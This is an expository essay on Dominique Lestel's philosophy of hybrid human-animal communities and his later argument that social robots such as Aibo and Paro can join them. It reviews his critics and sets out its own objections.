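# Dominique Lestel's hybrid communities of humans, animals and machines

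## Who Lestel is and what he was arguing against

Dominique Lestel is a French philosopher at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris who writes about how humans live with animals. His best-known idea is the hybrid community, a lasting association of humans and other beings, mostly animals, who share meaning, interests and affects (the feelings and attachments, good or bad, that bind them). He has since extended the idea to robots, although he became known for denying that animals are machines.

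In much of his early research, Lestel studied laboratories as an anthropologist, including those where scientists study ants. The biographical note to his talk *Ethology, Ethnology, and Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* describes him as a founding member of the ENS's department of cognitive science. Since 1998 he has also worked at France's Muséum national d'Histoire naturelle, where he became director of a research group on animal cognition. He has observed orangutans in the field and led research in Amazonia on how the Teko, an Amerindian people, share their lives with animals. He calls this way of working field philosophy.

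Lestel draws mostly on ethology, the scientific study of animal behaviour, and ethnology, the comparative study of human societies and cultures. His own subject, "philosophical ethology", spans both. Creative Disturbance's profile *Dominique Lestel* describes it as exploring how humans become what they are through a life shared with animals, plants, fungi, partly autonomous artifacts and ghosts. In an August 2012 interview with Estebanez (2013), in *Penser les communautés hybrides*, Lestel said that people in the West who meet an unfamiliar being ask what it is and how it differs from them, whereas he prefers to ask what it can do and what one can do to it. Ghosts therefore belong in his subject whatever their nature, because people act on account of them and so change the physical world.

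### The animal as a mechanism

Lestel argues against a style of animal science that he calls "realist-Cartesian", after René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher associated with the idea that animals are machines. In *What Capabilities for the Animal?*, Lestel (2011) identifies two convictions behind it: that an animal's behaviour is independent of the observer, who should ideally be as good as absent, and that chains of causes explain everything the animal does. For the behaviourists, the psychologists who shaped the field for much of the twentieth century, those causes were stimuli and the reflexes they set off. Cognitive scientists added an information processor between stimulus and response. Lestel regards this as only a change of mechanism, since researchers can still explain what an animal does without asking what the situation means to it.

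He illustrates the point by comparing a falling stone with a falling cat. He argues that you can calculate the stone's fall but not the cat's, because the cat anticipates what will happen and acts accordingly. But the cat's body as a whole falls much as the stone does, and physiologists describe the twist that lands it on its feet as a reflex. His ant example is better. The biologist Jean-Louis Deneubourg has proposed that an ant that loses its way to a known source of food may stumble on a richer one, so errors can be useful. For Lestel, this is about as much novelty as a mechanist can admit, because chance produces it and evolution keeps it, without the ant inventing anything. He wants an ethology that expects animals to innovate and observers to be surprised.

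Lestel calls the alternative "bi-constructivist" because the animal constructs its world by interpreting what happens, and the ethologist constructs an account of how the animal does so. This changes what counts as good evidence. A realist-Cartesian worries that the observer will contaminate the animal's behaviour, whereas Lestel asks why the animal is so easy to influence. He also defends anecdotes. In 35 years of watching chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania, researchers saw subordinates rebel together only once, and a method that excludes one-off events would have discarded that observation.

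It is unclear how far this commits him. He writes that causes remain necessary but are not sufficient. At one point he allows that the ethologist can stay neutral about the animal's interpretations and offer them only as descriptions of its behaviour, which many mechanists could accept. Elsewhere he goes further and treats giving meaning to events as a mark of living things. He also concedes that his contrast between the two camps is "somewhat artificial".

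Lestel's complaint is partly about institutions. He told Estebanez that behaviourism lay on the behavioural sciences like a lead weight until at least the 1980s, and that around 2002 a thesis jury told one of his students, who worked on orangutans, that it was not serious to speak of animal culture. A scientist may treat a cat as a bundle of reflexes in the laboratory and as a member of the family at home, and she gets into trouble only when she looks at the laboratory cat the way she looks at her own. By 2012 Lestel granted that most ethologists would accept something like animal cultures, but he thought that jobs and funding still went to mechanists. He gave no figures for this, and ethologists themselves gathered much of the evidence he uses against mechanism.

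Taylor, reviewing Lestel's 2010 book *L'animal est l'avenir de l'homme*, reports that Lestel distinguishes Descartes's animal-machine from the *animal machiné*, a living being that turns itself into an automaton to cope with mistreatment. If Lestel is right, a laboratory that treats animals badly enough could lead them to become the machines its experimenters expected to find.

Lestel also thinks universities distort the study of humans and animals by assigning animals to ethologists and humans to anthropologists and sociologists. In an extract from his 2001 book, he argues that this arrangement presupposes an absolute split between humans and all other animals. It leaves no discipline responsible for studying a shepherd, a dog and a flock together. Michalon and Doré (2020) make a similar complaint in *Learning from Animals*, a review of a book by the sociologist Dominique Guillo, where they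 write that neither the social nor the natural sciences are currently invested in studying cultural relations between humans and animals. Lestel traces the split to a Western habit of defining humans by what animals supposedly lack, such as reason, speech and convention. In *« Posture Zoo-futuriste » et réanimalisation de l'humain*, he adds the sweeping claim that no other human culture of any period has had an equivalent.

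### Uexküll's separate worlds

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), who came from Estonia, had already put meaning at the centre of animal life. He asked what the world is like for a given animal, and used the word *Umwelt* for the world as it has significance for that animal. His famous example is a tick waiting on a twig. Very little in the wood matters to it: the smell of a mammal's skin, which makes it drop, then the warmth of the body it lands on and a bare patch where it can feed. Colours and birdsong are not part of its world. Feiten explains in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* that a physicist looking from outside sees a single world, but from the inside there are as many worlds as there are living subjects.

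Lestel wrote an introduction to a French edition of Uexküll. In *The Phenomenology of Animal Life*, Lestel, Bussolini and Chrulew (2014) credit Uexküll with taking seriously both the strangeness of animal points of view and the imagination needed to understand them. But Lestel finds Uexküll's worlds too rigid and closed, because they are entirely biological, have no history, and barely mix. A tick's world comes with being a tick, whereas a dog that has learned what a suitcase in the hall means has taken a piece of human life into its own world. Its owner, in turn, has probably learned to pack out of sight. Without this mixing of worlds, people and dogs could live side by side but could hardly form a community.

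### Three books

Lestel developed his answer in three books between 1996 and 2004. Many English readers will know them from extracts that the journal *Angelaki* translated in 2014 and Chrulew, Bussolini and Buchanan later republished as a book, *The Philosophical Ethology of Dominique Lestel*. The *General introduction* (2014) to the series groups him with Vinciane Despret and Roberto Marchesini, and describes all three as relatively unknown in English-language scholarship.

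*L'Animalité* (1996) begins with how Western writers have pictured animals, from feral children to Descartes's idea of animals as machines. Its second part introduces hybrid communities. The idea therefore predates the two later books by several years. In the translated extract, Lestel (2014) treats animality as something that develops between humans and animals, to the extent that they share meaning and interests while remaining strange to one another.

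*Les origines animales de la culture* (2001) argues that animals are subjects and that some of them have cultures. In a passage that the educational publisher Nathan reprints for school pupils, Lestel denies that animals are just other species of human. He wants scholars to stop using culture to establish what is unique to humans and to study the many cultures of very different creatures instead.

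Humpback whales are among Lestel's strongest cases. Drawing on the biologist Roger Payne, he reports in *Les origines animales de la culture* that a song usually lasts about fifteen minutes, and sometimes thirty, and contains between two and nine themes. All the whales in an ocean sing the same song, except in the Pacific, which divides into several zones. The whales gradually change its phrases and themes, and replace the whole song within about five years. Genetic inheritance could hardly explain such a quick change in animals that live for decades, so the whales presumably learn from one another. Lestel does not call the song a language. He mentions the suggestion that males sing to attract females and keep off rivals, and observes that no available theory explains why the song changes so much. For him, the whales have culture in the modest sense of a shared practice with a history, which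 challenges the view that only humans have culture.

Another case in the same book depends on a single animal. In 1982, in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, the primatologist Christophe Boesch noticed that the chimpanzees he studied changed direction abruptly only after a male called Brutus had drummed on tree trunks. Boesch recorded the drumming for sixteen months and thought he could interpret it. He took drumming on one tree and then another to indicate the direction of travel, and two bouts on the same tree within two minutes to mean a rest, which he recorded fourteen times. He thought Brutus could also combine the two messages, drumming once on a first tree and twice on a second to propose a new direction and an hour's rest. Brutus stopped doing this after the group lost four of its ten adult males in 1984. One observer's record of one chimpanzee and fourteen rests is weak evidence for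 a claim about chimpanzees in general. It is much better as a report about Brutus, and Lestel's next book defends reports of that kind.

In *L'Animal singulier* (2004), Lestel starts from the three blows that human vanity is supposed to have suffered: Copernicus took the Earth out of the centre of the universe, Darwin made humans animals, and Freud showed that they do not control their own unconscious. Lestel adds a fourth, that humans are not the only subjects. He also claims that some animals become individuals, and even persons, in communities with humans. In his sense of the word, an animal becomes a person through its particular relationships and the stories people tell about it, not by passing a test of intelligence. Such an animal can have a biography. In the 2011 article, Lestel describes each animal as standing where three histories cross: its species', its group's and its own.

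Wattana, an orangutan who grew up in the menagerie of the Jardin des Plantes in Paris, illustrates Lestel's point. She tied knots eagerly and well, although primatologists commonly believed that orangutans do not tie them. Lestel and colleagues cite *L'Animal singulier* when they argue that understanding her requires thinking about the singular animal instead of the species. Yet surveys found that other captive great apes tied knots too, which makes her less of an exception than the argument suggests. If these apes all lived among people and had access to rope, the surveys may support the idea of the hybrid community more than that of the singular animal.

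### Becoming human with others

Lestel thinks that company of this kind also shapes the humans in it. According to Taylor, the 2010 book claims that the human spirit needs the animal to become and remain human. Lestel similarly told Estebanez that we become human in our relations with beings who are not. He therefore asks how far humans and animals extend into each other, and has little interest in listing what separates them. His model comes from the physiologist Scott Turner, who describes small marine worms that build channels in beach sand to filter water for their bodies. A physiologist would call something that does this a kidney, which makes it hard to say where the worm stops and the beach begins.

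When Estebanez asked whether all this was a matter of relations, Lestel objected to the word. By "relation" he means here an occasional meeting between two beings who already exist. In a shared existence, the association comes first and the beings develop out of it. This is literally false of a woman and her dog, who each had a life before they met, but it is more plausible as a claim about what they become. After ten years together, each has different habits, skills and expectations than she would have had without the other. Estebanez asked whether the difference was really so radical, since people in a relation also come together and part, only over a shorter time. Lestel conceded that in a way it was not. He still maintained that the association comes before its members, and said that how beings enter into relation needed more exploration.

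## How a community of humans and animals works

Lestel worked out the idea of the hybrid community most explicitly with the anthropologist Florence Brunois and the ethologist Florence Gaunet. In *Etho-Ethnology and Ethno Ethology* (2006), the three define it as a community whose members share meaning, interests and affects.

Humans and animals share meaning when their interactions matter to both. For example, when a woman picks up the lead to walk her dog, the walk is a chore for her but a pleasure for the dog. They understand the lead differently, but each has learned what the other will do next. In Uexküll's terms, the two species have built part of a common world.

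Humans and animals can share interests without wanting the same thing. A shepherd wants lambs to sell, and a ewe presumably wants to keep hers. Their interests may conflict as long as each also has an interest in living together, which the ewe has because she gets grazing and protection. In *« Bêton »*, a paper on animals in cities whose title combines the French words for beast and concrete, Lestel also requires that everyone involved gain from the arrangement and find real satisfaction in it. Requiring only an interest in living together may be too weak a condition. A battery hen has an interest of a sort in staying on the farm, but only because breeders and farmers have left her hardly able to survive elsewhere.

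The affects that hold a community together need not be healthy. Lestel suspects that people and their pets are partly addicted to each other. He extends the point to zoo animals and their keepers, and to the animals that ethologists study.

### Apes in the classroom

The main example in the 2006 article is the attempt to teach language to apes. The psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner began the best-known of these experiments in Nevada in 1966, when they took in a young chimpanzee called Washoe and surrounded her with people who used American Sign Language. Other researchers tried plastic tokens or symbol keyboards. Scientists have mostly argued about whether the apes acquired language. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project in New York with a chimpanzee, Nim, concluded that Nim largely copied his teachers' signs to get what he wanted. Lestel and his co-authors are more interested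 in the life the apes and researchers shared.

One of Washoe's earliest signs was "more", which she first used to ask for more tickling. She and her companions both knew what was supposed to happen next, and that is enough for shared meaning, even if linguists doubt that the sign was a word. Terrace's finding does not refute this, since a chimpanzee who copies a sign because it gets him a banana has still learned something about what people do. But the finding does suggest that Nim and his teachers shared less than the teachers thought, since some of them believed he was talking to them.

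The apes gained food, games and company, and a way to ask for them. The researchers gained data, publications and in some cases fame. Their interests often clashed, because the researchers wanted to give lessons and the apes wanted to play. Attachment helped keep the experiments going, since the work took years of daily care and an ape that disliked its teacher could bite or refuse to cooperate.

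Attachment did not make Nim and the humans equal. When Terrace ended his project in 1977, Nim went back to the Oklahoma research centre where he was born, which later sold him to a medical laboratory. Humans had started the community and could end it. Lestel and colleagues accept that members of a hybrid community may have unequal standing and that the community may be violent, so calling a group a hybrid community does not imply that its members live together well.

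### Wolves in the Mercantour

Few people have ever raised a chimpanzee, so the ape experiments are an odd basis for a claim about how humans have always lived. Herding is a more ordinary case. In the early 1990s wolves from Italy returned to the Mercantour, a mountainous area of south-eastern France where shepherds graze sheep. An ecologist might begin with the predator-prey equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s:

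dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = baNP − mP

Here N is the number of prey and P the number of predators. Without predators the prey multiply at rate r, and without prey the predators die off at rate m. Predators kill in proportion to the product of the two numbers, as if wolves and sheep met at random, like molecules in a gas. The constant a reflects how often they meet and how likely a meeting is to kill the prey, and b is the rate at which eaten prey are converted into new predators.

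Lestel and colleagues object that predator-prey equations leave out how the agents interpret their situation. This simple version omits the shepherd and the dog, and none of its animals can learn. If the wolves discover that a certain dog barks a great deal but never attacks, they will kill more sheep, even though the numbers of wolves and sheep have not changed. An ecologist can reply that the parameter *a* need not be constant, and can make it depend on guard dogs or on the prey's fear. That is a good reply, so the objection applies only to using the equations alone. But explaining why *a* changed still requires finding out how the wolves interpreted the dog's behavior.

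Herders elsewhere interpret wolves quite differently, and they act accordingly. *Animal Autonomy and Intermittent Coexistences* (Stépanoff, Marchina and colleagues, 2017) compares six herding systems in Siberia and Mongolia. It reports that the Dörvöd of north-western Mongolia and the Nenets of the Siberian tundra regard the wolf as the spirits' dog and let it eat some of the herd. If it eats too much, they conclude that the herder has given offence. Several Siberian peoples had taboos against shooting wolves. Herders also benefit from wolves, because frightened reindeer run to the camp for shelter, and the Nenets acknowledge that wolves help them drive the herd.

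If so, the Nenets have an interest in living with wolves, while many shepherds in the Mercantour would say they have no such interest. Whether a wolf belongs to a hybrid community may therefore depend as much on the people as on the wolf. Lescureux (2006), in *Towards the necessity of a new interactive approach*, likewise wanted to combine ethnology, ecology and ethology to study Kyrgyz stockbreeders and the wolves around them.

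### Interpretation upon interpretation

The 2006 article distinguishes three layers of interpretation. Animals interpret what happens around them, including what people do; people interpret the animals; and people interpret one another's interpretations. For example, a park official may attribute a shepherd's account of an attack to the hope of compensation, while the shepherd suspects that the official knows wolves mainly from films. Scientists also belong in the third layer. According to the anthropology and art project Multispecies Salon, Vinciane Despret has pursued an "ethology of ethologists", studying how researchers and animals produce knowledge together.

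The members need time to learn to read one another. Lestel argues that these communities form slowly and demand commitment, and that outsiders easily misunderstand what happens within them. The humans also change, including in how they treat each other. He cites Nagisa Oshima's film *Max, mon amour* and suggests that its real subject might be what happens to family life when a family adopts an animal, in this case a chimpanzee.

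Lestel gives the example of a grandmother and her dog. He writes that the dog is part of the grandmother rather than something that belongs to her, and that a researcher should think of it as an extension of her. Both get up at six, and someone who studied only one of them might never discover why.

The example of the grandmother and the dog illustrates a shared routine well, but it is hard to reconcile with Lestel's belief that animals are subjects. If the dog is an extension of the grandmother, its interests can hardly conflict with hers. Lestel could answer that she is equally an extension of the dog, since he thinks humans and animals extend into each other, but in the passage about the grandmother he mentions only humans' capacity to extend into animals.

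### Studying both in the same way

Lestel wants a single method for studying the association between humans and animals, which he calls etho-ethnology. He compares combining an ethologist's notes on the dog with an ethnologist's notes on the grandmother to the lark pâté in a French joke, which is called half lark and half horse because it contains one lark and one horse. With etho-ethnology, researchers would study humans and animals in the same way and concentrate on the meanings around which they build their life together.

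« Bêton » gives few instructions for doing this. Stépanoff and colleagues give a practical example, although their method was not Lestel's. In Kamchatka, they used GPS to record the daily movements of a reindeer herd and its herders. The reindeer tended to head for their calving place, and the herders kept turning them back towards the pastures around the camp. This method treats both reindeer and herders as agents with their own destinations, and shows where their aims diverge.

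Lestel argues that the same method should apply to studying humans and animals, though he does not claim that they are the same. He calls it useless to object that humans speak and other animals do not, since nobody would refuse to study fish and birds in the same way just because fish swim and birds fly. He adds that language shapes the lives of animals as well as humans in these communities, because an animal that cannot talk may still respond to a human voice and its intonation.

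The comparison with fish and birds is limited because researchers only observe swimming and flying, whereas they also rely on speech as one of their main sources of evidence. A herder can tell a researcher that she has misunderstood him, but a reindeer can only behave in a way that she did not expect. Researchers can ask the same questions of humans and animals, but they will usually have better evidence for the humans' interpretations than for the animals'.

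Another objection is that the idea rests on anthropomorphism, attributing human thoughts and feelings to animals. Lestel replies that people should accept it cheerfully. Outside research, and to some extent inside it, he sees anthropomorphism less as an error than as a normal and often effective way of dealing with animals. People also enjoy it, and he sees no reason for them to stop. He wonders whether humans are themselves the product of centuries of anthropomorphism. Finally, he wants to understand how humans and animals live together, not to compile an ethogram, a catalogue of a species' behaviour.

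The last reply is the best. An owner who sees guilt in a dog's lowered head may be wrong about the guilt and still get on well with the dog, and a researcher who ignored the mistake would miss part of what keeps them together. But this only justifies studying anthropomorphism. The claim that the dog shares meaning or affection with its owner is about the dog, and the owner's conviction cannot establish it. Lestel needs separate evidence for that claim, such as what the dog does when the owner behaves differently.

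### Who belongs

For Lestel and colleagues, not every association of humans and animals is a hybrid community. The animals Lestel lists in « Bêton » show why a boundary is hard to draw. Some live in human families. Others, such as foxes and crows, live in town without belonging to a household. Some of these deal with people, while others carefully avoid them. He also lists the animals people eat, which he calls edible "crypto-animals" because city dwellers see them only once they are dead.

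A fox that never lets anyone near it shares little with humans beyond a street. A pig might belong to a community on a small farm, where someone knows its habits, but not in the city where people eat it. In the extract from *L'Animalité*, Lestel (2014) uses the phrase "zero degree" of the hybrid community, which his translator takes to mean either its lowest point or its starting point. The phrase suggests that community is a matter of degree, and the three conditions may work better for comparing associations than for deciding which ones count as communities.

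The herders of North Asia are useful for such a comparison because they do not force their animals to stay with them all the time. The Tozhu of southern Siberia let their reindeer graze unwatched, and the animals usually come back to camp after a few days. People give them salt by hand and collect men's urine for them to drink, because reindeer love the salt in it. Since the reindeer could go elsewhere, their return is better evidence of an interest in living together than a fenced animal's presence would be. The evidence is still imperfect, because the herders tie up the leading animals all day to keep them used to people.

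Stépanoff argues in *Human-animal "joint commitment" in a reindeer herding system* that herders and reindeer can cooperate with very little common knowledge and poor means of communication. The herders get the animals to return without any plan that both sides clearly share.

Mongolian lasso-pole horses seem to share much more meaning with their riders. According to Stépanoff and colleagues, herders say the horse must understand which animal the rider wants to catch, then follow it on its own, sometimes with the reins loose. Once the noose is on the animal, the horse braces its legs so the rider can hold the captive. Both arrangements work, so a community may need less shared meaning than Lestel's emphasis on it suggests.

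The herders are also wary of affection. The Khakas of southern Siberia forbid both caressing and beating livestock, and Mongolian herders say that too much attachment would make slaughter too painful. Stépanoff and colleagues call the result "intermittent coexistence", in which periods of close cooperation alternate with periods when the animals look after themselves. Lestel's definition can accommodate this if affects include respect and wariness. He complained to Estebanez that pets have lost much of their otherness by becoming family members, which the herders seem to have avoided with their own animals.

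Herders also kill their animals. An Eveny herder in Yakutia makes one cut in a reindeer's neck, wipes the knife on its fur while apologising to it, and then stabs it in the heart. Mongolian herders may tell the animal that they are killing it by mistake. Stépanoff and colleagues take such precautions as a sign that herders treat livestock as beings with feelings and a will. This is a reasonable claim about the herders, but the reindeer may not share their view, and an apology is not evidence that it had an interest in the arrangement.

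### What others have made of it

Much later work uses the idea to rethink domestication. *Hybrid Communities* (Stépanoff and Vigne, 2019), a collection that joins archaeology and biology with the social sciences, treats domestication as a process that blurs the line between natural and artificial. The contributors write about dogs, horses and reindeer, but also about olive trees, mosquitoes and viruses. This breadth makes the term "hybrid community" more useful to archaeologists but less precise. Farmers and olive trees may depend on each other for generations, but it is hard to see how a tree could feel affection or resentment.

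Bogaard, Allaby and colleagues (2021) go further in *Reconsidering domestication from a process archaeology perspective*. They think hybrid communities that are neither simply wild nor simply domestic are everywhere. They explain that until the eighteenth century a domestic animal was one that lived near the house, which is why the house sparrow is still called *Passer domesticus*. The idea of domestication as human control over breeding owes much to nineteenth-century societies that tried to acclimatise exotic species in Europe.

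Bogaard and colleagues define domestication broadly, as relationships that persist for many reasons, usually because both sides are presumed to benefit. They also credit organisms with goals of their own. Their account includes Lestel's shared interests and a little of his shared meaning, but it does not require affects.

Historians have applied the idea to medieval falconers and their birds. They have also asked whether butchers in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Toulouse could form a hybrid community with the animals they were about to slaughter. Scholars still debate the common view that domestication is necessarily a form of domination, and *Animal Domestication, World History and Multispecies Relations* (2026) discusses the case that Despret, Donna Haraway and Jocelyne Porcher make against it. Lestel's definition leaves the question open because unequal and violent communities qualify,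 so the three conditions alone can't establish whether a given herd is badly treated.

In a review in Books & Ideas, the sociologist Dominique Guillo complains that research on culture suffers from an "identity bias", in which scholars look for culture among similar creatures and then find that it makes them more similar. He sees the same bias even in work on humans and animals. His criticism partly applies to Lestel, because all three of Lestel's conditions are kinds of sharing. But Lestel also insists that the members remain strange to one another, and the woman and her dog can share a lead without agreeing on what it is for.

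The anthropologist Jean-Pierre Digard, a specialist in domestication, is harsher. According to an essay in Books & Ideas, he dismissed much recent work on human-animal relations as "obscurantism", and argued that the rise of animal protection had shaped this work by eroding the idea of a radical boundary between humans and animals. Bogaard and colleagues also credit him with observing that pictures of Lord Rothschild in a carriage drawn by zebras illustrate both the power and the fallacy of the view that humans are masters of animals, so he does not simply defend that view. Digard's charge is against a field, but it could extend to Lestel, who openly attacks the boundary, though a political motive would not make the idea false.

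Lestel's later writing is more open to criticism. Lestel and Taylor (2013), in *Shared life*, say it is wrong to think that we live with animals, because we are animals and animals are us. They compare humans and animals to the fingers of a hand. They still insist that people share their lives with particular animals and never with animals in general, but they now count parasitism and disease as forms of hospitality. A tapeworm shares a life with its host, but it does not obviously share meaning or affects, and the host has no interest in keeping it. One reason to prefer the 2006 definition is that it can exclude the tapeworm. Lestel and Taylor also fault the ecological thinker Paul Shepard for paying too little attention to artificial animals, and the 2006 article had already said that studies of hybrid communities should include artifacts.

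## Lestel's case for robots as members

The 2006 article proposes studying autonomous and intelligent artifacts as well. This is a modest proposal, since a researcher can study a farm's tractor without counting it as a member of the community. By 2012 Lestel was closer to a stronger claim. He told Estebanez that people are losing the arrangements with animals that made them human, and are developing very interesting new ones with machines. He also expected companion machines to outnumber animals within a few years, first in Japan. This has not happened, and Japanese households still keep millions of dogs and cats.

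Lestel (2017), in *How Machines Force Us to Rethink What It Means to Be Living*, makes the stronger claim. The article is about social robots, which engineers build to interact with humans, animals or one another. It wanders through puppets, cyborgs and theories of the gift, but its main argument has five steps:

1. No single biological definition settles which things are living.
2. William James on love and Alan Turing on intelligence show that a person who recognises such a quality in another being helps to settle whether that being has it.
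3. Life works in the same way. Something is living for me if I meet it as a point of view that encounters mine.
4. A robot can bring about such a meeting without feeling anything, because feigned affection can cause real affection.
5. Humans and robots can therefore form hybrid communities in which they negotiate, among other things, whether the robots are living.

### Life without a definition

Lestel objects to drawing a boundary around living things and then looking for conditions that everything inside it meets. Nobody agrees on which criteria matter, or on whether viruses and crystals meet them. He also asks what entitles Westerners to treat as alive only what their own culture recognises as alive. He concludes that biologists are "only consultants" on the subject.

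A definition of life can leave viruses in doubt and still exclude a plastic dog, so hard cases do not show that there are no easy ones. Lestel is more persuasive when he writes that existence is at stake, rather than life in the strict sense, and that a person attributes to a robot "if not life, then at least a life". A biologist could accept that, but "living" would then mean something like "able to share my existence", and calling a robot living would claim much less than the word suggests.

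### A sweetheart and a test

In a note published in 1908, the American philosopher William James imagined an artificial woman exactly like a real one. He denied that a man could love her, because her tenderness would consist of symptoms with no consciousness behind them. Lestel adopts the structure of this argument but not its conclusion. He points out that James describes love in the second person, meaning that whether I fall in love depends on how I think the other person sees me. The artificial woman fails because she gives James no opportunity to believe that she cares about him.

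James had already stipulated that the artificial woman was outwardly perfect, and he still thought nobody would accept her as an equivalent. His example therefore counts against Lestel's conclusion more than for it, even though it seems to leave an opening for a more convincing machine.

Lestel thinks belief is too ill-defined to base an argument on, and that Turing found a substitute. In the test that Turing, the British computing pioneer, proposed in 1950, a questioner exchanges messages with a human and a computer in separate rooms. The computer counts as intelligent if the questioner takes it for the human. Turing offers this procedure in place of a definition, and Lestel compares it to admission to a club, where a candidate belongs if a member approves. He also finds it paradoxical that Turing assesses how well a machine communicates by preventing the participants from seeing, hearing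 or touching one another.

A chess club's vote can settle whether a woman is a member but not whether she is a good player. Turing's questioner can also be wrong, and has no particular wish for the machine to succeed, which is why the result is informative. Someone who buys a robot dog knows that it is a robot and probably hopes to love it. Lestel's procedure is closer to an adoption than to a test, because he makes this kind of desire a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for an artifact to come alive.

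### Meeting a point of view

Lestel then applies the procedure to life. In his account, I consider you living if, when we meet, I can attribute to you a will, a desire or simply a point of view that encounters mine. It helps if your attention is on me. Philosophers such as Martin Buber and George Herbert Mead had argued that people become selves by addressing one another, but they were thinking mainly of humans talking to humans or to God. Lestel extends the idea to machines and to any meeting of points of view, including those without conversation.

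On the way he offers a more general formula, that living beings are all the beings that at least one other living being recognises as living. This is circular. If R(y, x) means that y recognises x as living, the set L of living beings must satisfy

L = {x : R(y, x) for some y in L other than x}

and more than one set can do so. The empty set does, because it contains nobody to recognise anything. So would a pair of robots that recognised each other and nothing else. If we start with humans instead, anything that a single human recognises comes in, followed by anything that it recognises in turn. Lestel is relaxed about strange members. In a footnote he treats all prey as living, and when he considers the objection that creatures sometimes eat earth, he answers that some earth must then be living.

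The second-person version avoids the circle because it concerns only what is living for me. But it creates a problem for Lestel's work on animals. He accepts that a being may be living according to every biologist and still not be living in my life, if it fails to convince me. Suppose a scientist sees her laboratory cat as a bundle of reflexes. She finds no point of view in it, so the cat is not living for her, and this criterion gives Lestel no reason to call her mistaken. Yet he criticised the mechanists for overlooking what the situation meant to the cat. His case for animals depends on their having a point of view whether or not anyone recognises it, just as a tick had an Umwelt before Uexküll described it. His case for robots requires only that somebody attribute a point of view to them.

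### The child and the Aibo

Lestel describes a child who becomes distraught because someone wants to replace her Aibo, a robot dog made by Sony, with an identical one. A positivist would call the relationship an illusion, he writes, but the child's distress is as real as any other. He calls this the non-transitivity of the simulation of affects, meaning that the robot's simulated feelings cause real ones in the child. As a result, he thinks, she gives the robot a status that is not quite a dog's but is very different from a toaster's.

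Lestel is right about the child's distress, but it proves less than he suggests. People cry over characters in novels, and a child may refuse a new copy of a worn teddy bear, even though the bear does not simulate affection. The example mainly shows that the child is attached to this particular Aibo, with which she has a history. That history connects the example with Lestel's earlier argument, in *L'Animal singulier*, that relationships and stories can make an animal a person. By that argument, an Aibo could have a biography too, but so could the teddy bear.

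In the same passage Lestel writes that, from a relational perspective, there is no difference between affection and its simulation. But non-transitivity depends on that difference, since otherwise it would be unremarkable that simulated feelings cause real ones. Perhaps he means that the difference does not matter to the child. In that case the child loves the Aibo but it neither loves nor resents her, so the condition of shared affects is as hard for the Aibo to meet as for the olive tree.

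### Making room for Paro

The article concludes that the aim of social robots is hybrid communities in which the members negotiate, among other things, the agents' "very status as living". Lestel thinks people as well as machines must change for this to work. One way is to become more like a machine, which he calls *s'enmachiner*. He is wry about Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics professor who in 1998 put a chip in his arm so that a computer could follow him around his department, open doors for him and turn on lights. Lestel would rather people take up engaging fictions that make them rethink what can be alive.

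Lestel's example is Paro, a companion robot shaped like a small seal. He writes that Paro becomes alive because people come to love it, through the affection it lavishes on them and they return, and not because it tells them that it loves them. They have to offer it a setting in which it can live and then, to some extent, leave it alone. He compares this to *wu wei*, a Taoist term for a positive kind of passivity, and thinks that Westerners find it difficult because their culture prizes action. An owner who lets Paro lie on the sofa and moves over for it has begun to offer it such a setting, while one who keeps switching it on to show visitors what it can do is treating it as a gadget.

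Lestel uses the puppet as his model. He quotes the historian Sally Jane Norman, who writes that puppeteers say their puppets surprise them, and that a tic they first took for a handicap can become part of a character. In 1993 he told a conference in Brussels that artificial life belonged to both the history of automata and the history of puppets, but the engineers in the audience rejected this.

Lestel does not believe that human willingness alone can make an artifact a member of a hybrid community. He says a toaster will always be a toaster, whatever we dream of doing with it. Yet he approves of a remark by the Swiss artist Christian Denisart that people would become attached to a coffee machine if someone gave it two wheels and eyes. The artifact apparently has to contribute something, such as movement or a gaze. Lestel calls this a two-sided effort but does not say how much the machine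 must contribute.

Lestel gives little weight to the sceptic's objection that Paro's owners have hypnotised themselves. He argues that people share their lives with a robot in practice, in a concrete world that keeps changing, rather than merely perceiving it. In his view, they treat the robot as if it were living without first discovering that it is, and this treatment makes it living.

A banknote is money because people treat it as money, and they are not deluded in doing so. Membership of a household may be similar. If a family gives Paro a name, argues about who should look after it and will not go on holiday without it, then Paro has a place in the family, and a visitor who called it "only a machine" would miss something about how these people live. But treating something as if it feels pain does not make it feel pain. Likewise, if Paro has no interest in being stroked, stroking it will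 not create one. Lestel's reply therefore supports the claim that Paro has a role among humans, but not that it has a point of view.

Shared practice can also expose an illusion. A woman learns about her dog partly when it does something she did not expect, and Paro, which reacts to touch and sound, passes an easy version of the same test. But the mechanistic account that Lestel thinks is false of cats seems true of Paro, because its designers can explain what it does without asking what the situation means to it, and their explanation does not seem to leave anything out.

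### Machines that capture desire

Lestel says robots gain their place by arousing and manipulating desire. He calls them libidinal machines, and he describes a social robot as a trap for our wish to share a life with it. He finds the idea of libidinal machines in the anthropologist Natasha Schüll's work on digital gambling machines in Las Vegas casinos, although she does not use the term.

Schüll found that designers build the machines to bring on what gamblers call "the zone", a state of absorption in which time, money and their own bodies stop mattering. To reach it, gamblers have to be alone and uninterrupted. They also need a steady rhythm and choices to make, even if the casino has rigged those choices. Speed is especially important because it makes them feel in control. Money becomes a means of staying at the machine. "It's not about winning; it's about continuing to play," one gambler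 told Schüll.

Lestel warns that applying this analysis directly to robots would be dangerous. He still uses it to hypothesize that one way of being alive is to make other living beings depend on you. A living being would then be an agent that "squats" in another's feelings. This reverses the Turing test as he reads it, because the machine takes hold of the observer instead of waiting for the observer to admit it.

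His caution is justified, because a slot machine captures desire extremely well and hardly anyone supposes that it is alive. Elsewhere in the article, Lestel borrows James Carse's distinction between finite games, which people play to win, and infinite games, which they play to keep playing. He sees life with a social robot as a potentially infinite game. But Schüll's gambler also plays to keep playing, at least until her money runs out, so Lestel needs another way to distinguish a companion from a slot machine. One possible difference is that the gambler has to be alone, whereas a member of a community should draw people into a life with others.

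He does not develop this, and he has little patience with the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who worries that engineers can make a robot say "I love you". He thinks her framework is too conventional.

### Friction

Lestel's later work puts more weight on conflict, in contrast to Paro's affection. In 2018 he organised a symposium with the roboticist Gentiane Venture and the philosopher Matthew Chrulew. The announcement published by the French Embassy in Tokyo (2018) includes the question of what will become of the family if father, mother and children "(and the dog)" live with artificial agents in permanent competition with the humans.

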